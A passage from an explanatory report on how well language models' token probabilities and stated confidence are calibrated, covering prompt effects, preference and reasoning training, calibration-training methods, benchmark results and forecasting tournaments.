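| Question, with "Answer:" starting the model's reply | 18.5% | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, with "Answer:" starting the reply | 56.2% | 0.722 |
| Request for a guess and its probability, with "Guess:" starting the reply | 73.2% | 0.757 |

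These token probabilities are geometric means. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it ranked answers better than token probability in the first two rows and worse in the last two.

After the bare question in the first row, the ECEs of the two signals differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the prompt in the last row, which had produced the answers, changed this gap by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which signal was better calibrated, counting only reversals too large to be explained by sampling error. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the switch changed it by 0.189 on average, again with 8 clear reversals.

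Neither prompt gave better calibration everywhere. Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the full prompt. An average probability of 73% is much closer than 15% to the accuracy of a model that gets 80% of answers right, but 15% is closer if the model gets only 30% right. The change in AUROC is harder to correct because the prompt changed how the answers rank by probability, and rescaling can't restore the original ranking.

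Adding the instruction to give just a short guess had the largest effect, changing the ECE gap by 0.175. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply changed it by only 0.031. The instruction likely matters because, after a bare question, a chatbot may well start a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even if the model would go on to name the same person. An instruction to write only the answer removes many of these other wordings, so more of the remaining variation is about which answer is right. Kim and Kang do not attribute the shift to any single element of the prompt, but another of their results fits this explanation. When the models chose among lettered options and both prompts asked for just a letter, the ECE shift was 0.057 or less for four of the five models.

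Stated confidence also depended on wording. When researchers supplied a correct trivia answer in its standard form, the models gave it 11 points more confidence than they gave another accepted form of the same answer. A correct answer got only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it got less. This matters for an AI fact-finder because users will often supply the claim themselves. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence affected stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer.

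The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason first, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown. They turned their results into a checklist for comparing the two signals.

| Choice | What to report | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | An answer's token probability was 19 points higher than a rival's in the prompt that produced it, but about equal after the bare question |
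| Scored answer | That the token probability and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead cut the average from 73% to 27% |
| Scoring context | The full text before the answer, and where the answer starts | ECE gap moved by 0.287 |
| Combining tokens | The formula, such as the geometric mean | ECE gap moved by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Correctness rule | How the researchers graded answers, and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but 0.005 after the full prompt |
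| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | The ECE result depended on the model's accuracy |
| ECE method | The estimator and its bins | ECE gap moved by at most 0.027 on average |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the gap, with a winner only if they exclude zero | Only 8 of 13 apparent AUROC reversals were clear |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording | Stated confidence moved by 11 points |

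### Does stated confidence guide what a model does?

Evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected to how it answers, rather than made up when someone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form an internal representation of confidence while answering, before there is any sign that someone will ask for a rating. This representation contains information that token probabilities lack.

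Internal confidence also affects behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer questions. In Gemma 3, they added a pattern of activations associated with either low or high confidence. At the highest strength, the model declined 66.5% of questions with the low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the high-confidence pattern. Token probability and stated confidence each captured only part of this internal state.

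Stated confidence may have more to do with the model's willingness to stand by an answer than with the answer's truth. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them separately whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across 46 tests, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probability showed no such difference. In the models that did not reason first, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. What remained still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Stated confidence can still be the better signal in practice. In the reasoning models, it ranked answers better than token probability in four of seven comparisons.

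Models also use their confidence poorly when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, models did adjust to the threshold when the prompt stated it, so the difficulty may be in working it out from the penalty.

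Wang and colleagues then applied the right threshold to the stated confidence outside the model. On very hard questions with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models. The improvement supports Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the source reports a probability and someone else weighs the consequences. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was too high to take at face value, even with the right threshold.

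### Incoherence and miscalibration

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its choices. The researchers gave models patient descriptions from four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation the model gave the probability of a condition, and in another it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases per task with five repetitions.

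The main test makes no assumption about how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. If a choice depends only on the stated probability, the patient's true condition should not help to predict the choice once that probability is known. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability of illness to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses illness in 18 of the 30 ill patients (60%) and in 14 of the 70 healthy ones (20%). The model is not told who is ill, so no weighting of mistakes could produce this difference by itself. Its choices must draw on information that the 30% leaves out.

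All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often only slightly. Adding the true condition improved predictions of the model's choice by 0% to 23%. Some of this improvement could arise if a model treats certain kinds of patient differently for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, so the researchers repeated the analysis and included the patient's details. The improvement was usually smaller but remained significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

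Three further tests gave mixed results:

- **Higher probabilities and choices.** As the stated probability rises, a model should become more likely to diagnose the condition than to rule it out. Only Llama on the diabetes task clearly violated this. Violations were more common when one of the choices was to defer, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.
- **Different scoring rules.** A belief about a patient should not depend on how someone will score it. For three of the four model settings, naming a scoring rule changed the probabilities about as much as simply asking again. For Llama, the typical change was about 22 points. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning changed the probabilities of every model more.
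- **Adding up.** If a model says that half of such patients smoke, and that the risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for others, it should give 20% when it doesn't know whether the patient smokes. The models' errors on checks of this kind were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model, and no model was consistently best.

Failures like these are incoherence, meaning that a model's probabilities conflict with each other or with its choices. A model is miscalibrated when its probabilities don't match the outcomes. A doctor who sincerely believes that every 30% risk is 60%, and treats patients accordingly, is coherent but miscalibrated. The model with the 100 patients is incoherent but calibrated, because 30% of them are ill. Recalibrating it would change nothing, and Yamin and colleagues found the same violations in their main test after recalibrating the models' probabilities.

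A hospital can still take the calibrated 30% at face value if it has no other information. But it could do better by also looking at the model's choices, because 18 of the 32 patients the model diagnosed (56%) are ill, compared with 12 of the other 68 (18%). Coherence isn't enough for trust either. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that reported random probabilities and made unrelated random choices would pass their main test. Some coherence tests do have the advantage that they don't require known outcomes, which the section on testing covers.

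### Certifying a procedure

There is no special reason to treat any one of the five signals as the model's real probability. A standard should therefore certify the number produced by a complete procedure: the model version and settings, the full prompt, the signal and how to compute it, and any recalibration. The developer can choose the signal that best separates true claims from false ones under that prompt, then correct its calibration using past outcomes.

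The correction is also specific to the procedure it was fitted on. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to a model's token probabilities after one prompt, then applied it to the same model's probabilities for the same answers after another prompt. When they fitted and tested the correction on the same prompt, the Brier score was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the full prompt. With the correction from the other prompt, the score rose to about 0.32 in both cases, which is worse than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time.

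For the bridge board, a certificate might cover a procedure in which one version of a model receives inspection records in a fixed format and estimates the probability of a dangerous defect ten times, and the average is then corrected against earlier inspections. If the vendor updates the model or rewrites the prompt, someone has to repeat the test. The certificate would not cover a probability that a board member gets by asking the same model in her own words. A developer who wants to offer certified probabilities in a chatbot could have the chatbot send each claim to the tested procedure and report the result.

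## What does preference training do to the model's confidence?

A language model trained only to predict text often has well-calibrated token probabilities. After further training to give answers people prefer, those probabilities are often much too high. The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model included calibration charts from before and after this later training, and only the first closely followed the diagonal, where confidence matches accuracy. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, cite the report as the first observation of the problem. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but the mathematics of preference training suggests that the effect isn't unique to it.

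Preference training has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Why next-word prediction helps calibration

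During the first stage of training, a model's penalty for each token of text is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability it gave that token. This score is strictly proper. Suppose some exam questions look alike to the model, and the text continues with answer A in 70% of them and answer B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of r, its expected penalty is

−0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r),

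which is lowest at r = 0.7. The penalty there is 0.61, compared with 1.19 at r = 0.98, so training discourages overconfidence.

The 70% is a frequency in text. If 70% of the texts on a subject repeat a misconception, the model learns to give that misconception a probability of 70%. Its probabilities are calibrated to the truth only where claims that appear in 70% of the texts are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages, as with exam questions printed with their answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), whose paper *ConfTuner* builds on this property of proper scores, add that calibration in practice also depends on data quality, model design and how the optimization goes.

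### How 60% becomes 98%

In RLHF, the reward model is also trained with a proper score. Researchers usually assume that if two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the share of raters who prefer the first is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Fitting this formula with the logarithmic score gives rewards that reproduce the raters' actual shares, so there is no overconfidence at this stage. For example, if 60% prefer the first answer, the difference in rewards is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

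The overconfidence comes from the next step, in which the language model maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty has a strength β. If the original model gave the first answer probability π₀ and the new one gives it π, the new model maximizes

πr₁ + (1 − π)r₂ − β[π ln(π/π₀) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

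π/(1 − π) = π₀/(1 − π₀) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the odds of the first become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so the model gives a probability of 98.3% to an answer that 60% of raters preferred.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove a general version in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the best policy under either RLHF or DPO gives it a probability proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β). In the example, with β = 0.1, 0.6¹⁰ divided by 0.4¹⁰ is again about 58. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100.

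| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

On a factual question, preference training can erase the original model's calibration. Suppose the original model gave an answer a well-calibrated probability of 70%. With β = 0.1, training raises that to 99.3% if 60% of raters prefer the answer and lowers it to about 4% if 60% prefer the alternative.

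Preference training can also change the ranking of answers, which recalibration can't undo. Suppose the original model gave its answers to two questions probabilities of 90% and 55%. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer and 65% prefer the second, both end up near 99.8%, with the second slightly ahead.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. Developers also have a reason to accept some sharpening. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used set of comparisons, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Where it is noise, favouring the majority preference improves the answers.

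They tested the prediction about calibration by applying DPO to a small model, Mistral-7B. The trained model was less well calibrated than the original on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their remedy splits the penalty into a part that keeps the model close to the original and a part that keeps its answers varied, so developers can adjust each separately. Models trained with slightly more variety than DPO allows were more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model, but adding enough variety to match the raters' shares exactly made the answers worse.

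### Preference collapse

The proof concerns answers that raters have compared, whereas calibration tests mostly use exam questions that no rater has seen. Xiao and colleagues propose that what they call preference collapse links the two. In preference collapse, a model learns to put nearly all its probability on the preferred answer in each training pair, and then does the same with new choices. Given four options, it strongly favours one, whether or not that option is correct.

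Xiao and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of four openly available models on exam questions, using the probabilities of the four option letters. The error ranged from 0.142 to 0.201, and the models were mostly overconfident. The researchers chose these four for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 partly because its calibration was decent, so the results don't support their claim that the problem is universal. One of the four, Vicuna, is also doubtful evidence, because the paper lists it as an RLHF model but describes its training as fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared. Preference training can evidently damage calibration badly, but the size of the damage has to be measured for each model.

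Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished chatbot to give the correct letter on 3,000 exam questions, using the same logarithmic score as next-word prediction. They compared it with temperature scaling, which recalibrates the model by dividing its raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities less extreme. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the three training datasets and on science questions from a fourth dataset, ARC-Challenge.

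| Model | Training datasets: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

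Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on the training datasets and by 2 to 9 points on ARC. The improvement in calibration mostly carried over to ARC, although temperature scaling did as well or better there for two models. Xiao and colleagues did not report whether the new probabilities ranked answers better.

These figures concern the model's confidence in the option it chose. The researchers also checked the probabilities of all four options, which is closer to what a user of an AI fact-finder needs. On the training datasets, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning on this measure for every model.

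A second version of the method also trains on the wording of the questions and adds an explicit penalty for calibration error. Three of the models then got 83–85% of the questions right, up from about 62%, but their ECE was between 0.09 and 0.10. When the researchers trained on the calibration penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero and accuracy fell to about 25%, because the models had learned to guess at random and to report accurately that they were guessing.

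### Why stated confidence goes wrong

A model states its confidence as text, so next-word prediction teaches it to write the sort of number that people write after an answer. That training does not compare the number with how often the model's own answers are right.

Preference training may then push the number up, if raters prefer confident wording or reward models score it higher. According to the formula, even a slight preference could be enough. If, hypothetically, 60% of raters preferred "certainly" to "probably" in otherwise identical answers, a fully trained model with β = 0.1 would write "certainly" 98% of the time. This explanation is plausible but not established.

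The effect of reasoning training is easier to trace. Developers give a model maths or programming problems, check its answers automatically and reward it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model stated 10% or 99% confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this objective therefore does nothing to lower the model's confidence in wrong answers.

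Right-or-wrong rewards also distort token probabilities. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A model that answers A with probability π earns an average of

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π,

which is highest at π = 1. It does best by always answering A, so the probability it gives A no longer reflects the 60%. A penalty for leaving the original model would soften this, but some developers use none.

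In *CALIBER*, a study from the AI company Cohere, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) measured how such rewards affect stated confidence. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems. Accuracy rose, but the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502 in the smaller model and from 0.609 to 0.528 in the larger, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model answered 5% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.942, which implies an average confidence of about 99%.

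Other experiments showed less damage. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with right-or-wrong rewards, its ECE on maths fell from 0.472 to 0.199. But its accuracy rose by 27 points, almost exactly as much as the ECE fell, as would happen if the model had become right more often while staying equally confident. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.644 to 0.775. In all the experiments, the trained models were still overconfident.

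### Penalizing the written number

Li and colleagues' method, ConfTuner, applies a Brier score to the number a model writes. The model answers a question and then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to N. If it gives the number i a probability of qᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

Σ qᵢ(y − i/N)².

This is the model's expected Brier score when it picks a number at random from its own distribution. The researchers prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. Grading the model's answers is enough, so nobody has to tell it what that chance is.

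They trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and tested them on more HotpotQA questions and four other datasets. They trained Llama on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other two on one from 0 to 9.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE on the other four | Average AUROC on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
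| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Ranking improved along with calibration, and part of the gain carried over to the new datasets, but accuracy often fell slightly. Llama's accuracy dropped from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps. An ECE of 0.254 is still far too high to take the probabilities at face value.

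The trained Llama could also read GPT-4o's answers and estimate confidence in them. Its estimates had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A user who can't retrain a closed model could therefore train a small open one to judge the closed model's answers.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, builds the Brier score into reasoning training. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence c, the reward is

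z − (c − z)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, and since p² rises with p, the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

Without the separate reward for being right, a model could do perfectly by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%.

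Several groups have re-run RLCR, including Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table compares models trained with right-or-wrong rewards to models trained with RLCR.

| Re-run | Test | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Maths | 0.211 → 0.092 | 0.502 → 0.753 | 78.9% → 78.6% |
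| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Maths | 0.162 → 0.029 | 0.528 → 0.807 | 83.3% → 82.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths | 0.315 → 0.145 | 0.732 → 0.824 | 64.2% → 65.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Maths | 0.199 → 0.159 | 0.775 → 0.831 | 70.6% → 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming | 0.182 → 0.075 | 0.753 → 0.815 | 58.1% → 55.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained on maths, tested on general questions | 0.515 → 0.312 | 0.642 → 0.694 | 43.9% → 44.0% |
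| Fan and colleagues | Trained on programming, tested on maths | 0.335 → 0.170 | 0.734 → 0.815 | 56.4% → 51.5% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Trained on maths, tested on science | 0.400 → 0.130 | 0.503 → 0.618 | 59.9% → 42.8% |

Calibration and ranking improved in every row, including those with unfamiliar kinds of questions. Accuracy barely changed in most rows, but it fell by 5 points in one test on unfamiliar questions and by 17 in another. The mathematical guarantee that the two parts of the reward don't conflict holds only for a model that reaches the optimum.

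### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues argue that a reasoning model should give two probabilities. Before it starts, it can estimate only how often it solves questions like this one. Once it has an answer, it can estimate whether that answer is right. Their method, CALIBER, rewards the first probability for matching the model's success rate across attempts at the question, and the second for matching the outcome of the particular attempt. Both rewards use squared error, and a third reward depends on whether the answer is right.

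On maths, the ECE of the second number was 0.028 for the 7B model and 0.022 for the 30B model, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for both. Accuracy was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower, respectively, than with right-or-wrong rewards alone. These ECE figures are somewhat too low, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. The table shows the ECE for the tests on other subjects, which don't have this problem.

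| Questions | Model | Right-or-wrong rewards | RLCR | CALIBER | Accuracy with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 7B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 38.2% |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 63.0% |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 4.9% |

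The results for ranking were more mixed. On GPQA, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.585, the same as before any of this training, so its confidence had become far better calibrated but no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

The researchers swapped the two targets to check whether the pairing of numbers and targets mattered. The smaller model was slightly better calibrated on maths with the swapped pairing (an ECE of 0.024 instead of 0.028), but both models had a lower ECE with the original pairing on all three unfamiliar datasets.

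### Numbers the model never tries

Wang and colleagues identify an obstacle to every method that rewards stated confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes. They sampled answers from three open models before such training, and fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. If a model almost always writes 95%, training can rarely reward it for writing 40% on a hard question, even when 40% would earn more. They prove that if a model writes one number with probability 1 − ε, the total push that training can give to its choice of number is at most 2ε. For a model that writes the same number 99% of the time, that limit is 0.02.

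A model trained with RLCR had 39.1% lower accuracy on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 matches the 60% success rate. The researchers then pick equal numbers of answers for every target value, so that the training covers the whole range. The model learns the confidence figures from all the answers but the reasoning only from the right ones.

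Starting RLCR from this point lowered its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight maths benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general reasoning benchmarks. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths and from 0.694 to 0.713 on general reasoning, and accuracy rose by nearly 2 points on both. CalibSFT also improved average calibration and ranking for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. CalibSFT alone lowered the ECE on general reasoning from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. It had made the model less confident on unfamiliar questions but no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

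### Reading the confidence instead of writing it

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, measures confidence with two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of a written number. After the model answers and comments on its uncertainty, its confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two. This resembles P(True), except that training adjusts it directly. Because the ratio changes smoothly with the model's parameters, training can compute from the squared error exactly how to change them. A written number is a random draw, so training can only reward or penalize it after the fact.

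In one training run, a Qwen3-8B model trained with CREDO solved 75.3% of the maths problems, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. When Fan and colleagues trained the model on programming and tested it on maths, its ECE averaged 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. They found that CREDO improved accuracy as well as calibration. This is partly because they also used the model's confidence to guide how it learned to answer, giving more weight to attempts with surprising outcomes.

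Decision makers benefit from a finer scale of confidence. On the maths problems, the confidence that RLCR models wrote allowed only 15 different cut-off points, while CREDO's allowed 372. A bridge board with a 5% threshold needs an AI that can distinguish 2% from 8%, and a model that writes only a handful of round numbers may not do that.

Some of this precision is available without retraining. The researchers averaged all the numbers a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one it wrote. For the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, this raised the AUROC on maths from 0.775 to 0.864. The ECE hardly moved, from 0.199 to 0.192, so the average was much more informative but almost as overconfident.

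CREDO builds a bias into the model's stated confidence. Like CalibSFT, it trains that confidence towards a mixture of whether the answer is correct and how often the model succeeds on the question. Suppose the model solves a question 60% of the time and can tell that its current answer is certainly right. With eight attempts per question and an equal mixture, this objective rewards it most for reporting 82.5% rather than 100%. Fan and colleagues accept the bias because the mixture makes training more stable. A user who wants to take the number at face value would need to check and perhaps recalibrate it.

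### Questions without an answer key

All the calibration rewards require someone to know whether each answer is right, so the researchers trained on maths, programming and trivia. People often consult an AI fact-finder because nobody has the answer yet, so they depend on calibration carrying over from questions that developers could check. CALIBER's results on SimpleQA show that it can carry over very incompletely. After calibration training on maths, the two models were right about 5% of the time, but their ECE implies that their average stated confidence was still roughly 35% and 45%. Developers could have another AI grade open-ended answers, but the confidence would then be calibrated to the grader's verdicts, including its mistakes.

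Some users can build their own answer key. A road authority with a few thousand past inspection records knows which bridges turned out to have dangerous defects, and ConfTuner needed only 2,000 graded answers. The authority could train the model on the claim it cares about, that a bridge has a dangerous defect, instead of on the model's confidence in its answers to trivia questions.

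## How well calibrated are current models, and does it carry over to new questions?

In tests published in 2026, the best models' stated confidence was typically off by 7 to 13 percentage points, and many other models were off by 20 points or more. The errors also varied with the kind of question, so a good result on one test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

### Tests with known answers

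ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026) consists of 200 four-option questions, kept private to keep them out of training data. There are 50 questions of each of four types: picturing how objects move, multi-step arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The table shows the three best models, the five worst and a human volunteer. The last column gives the Brier score each would have got by always reporting their overall accuracy as their confidence.

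| | Right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
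| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The bottom five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always reports 25%. But even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse than that. One that gets 60% of the questions right and always reports 60% scores 0.24, because its outcomes are harder to predict than a guesser's. The last column gives a fairer comparison. It shows that the confidence of Claude Opus 4.1 was of some use, and that only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose confidence figures were nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%, did much worse than a constant report.

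Calibration differed by question type. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about moving objects and words from books but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. The better models were also underconfident about those facts. They reported 25%, as if guessing, but were right more often than that, perhaps because some wrong options were easy to rule out. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types.

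The benchmark is small and covers only multiple-choice questions in English. The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, set a harder task. They removed a run of steps from each of 200 formal proofs, typically more than half the proof, and asked 24 models to fill the gap or declare it impossible to fill. A program checked the results. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. These were the three best-calibrated models:

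| Model | Right | ECE | Error at the top confidence level | Largest error at any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

All the other models had an ECE above 0.2, mostly because they were overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro solved about as many problems as GPT-5.2 but had an ECE of 0.27, so skill at the task did not guarantee calibration. Two DeepSeek models wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4 out of 5. They often gave the complexity of the problem as the reason.

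Part of the measured error may come from converting confidence levels to percentages. The scale described level 4 as strong but not full confidence, and the researchers chose to treat that as 75%. Some levels may also have contained few answers. GPT-5.2's result at the top level is still impressive, and someone who acts only on near-certain answers could have relied on it. The bridge board has a 5% threshold, so it depends on the low end of the scale.

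Newer models are still overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and found that all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, at 10.1 points, and the largest was 59.6 points. The paper recommends using confidence only to sort answers into groups, then checking a sample from each group to estimate how many are right. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found a similar problem in programming. If a developer kept only code rated at least 80% likely to be secure, far less than 80% of it would be secure.

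Not every model is overconfident, so users can't simply subtract a few points from every figure. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) examined a released model that was underconfident at every level, with an average confidence of 55.3% and an accuracy of 76.7%. Its documentation suggested that it was overconfident. The reported ECE of about 0.21 was correct, but ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A user who lowered this model's figures because of the high ECE would have made them worse.

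### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a stricter test of calibration on new questions, because nobody knows the answers when the AI makes its predictions. Leading AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score as −0.26, a difference far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). These results don't prove that the teams are equal, because the 95% confidence interval for spring, −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with a modest advantage for either team. They also apply only to the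 best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it relies on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

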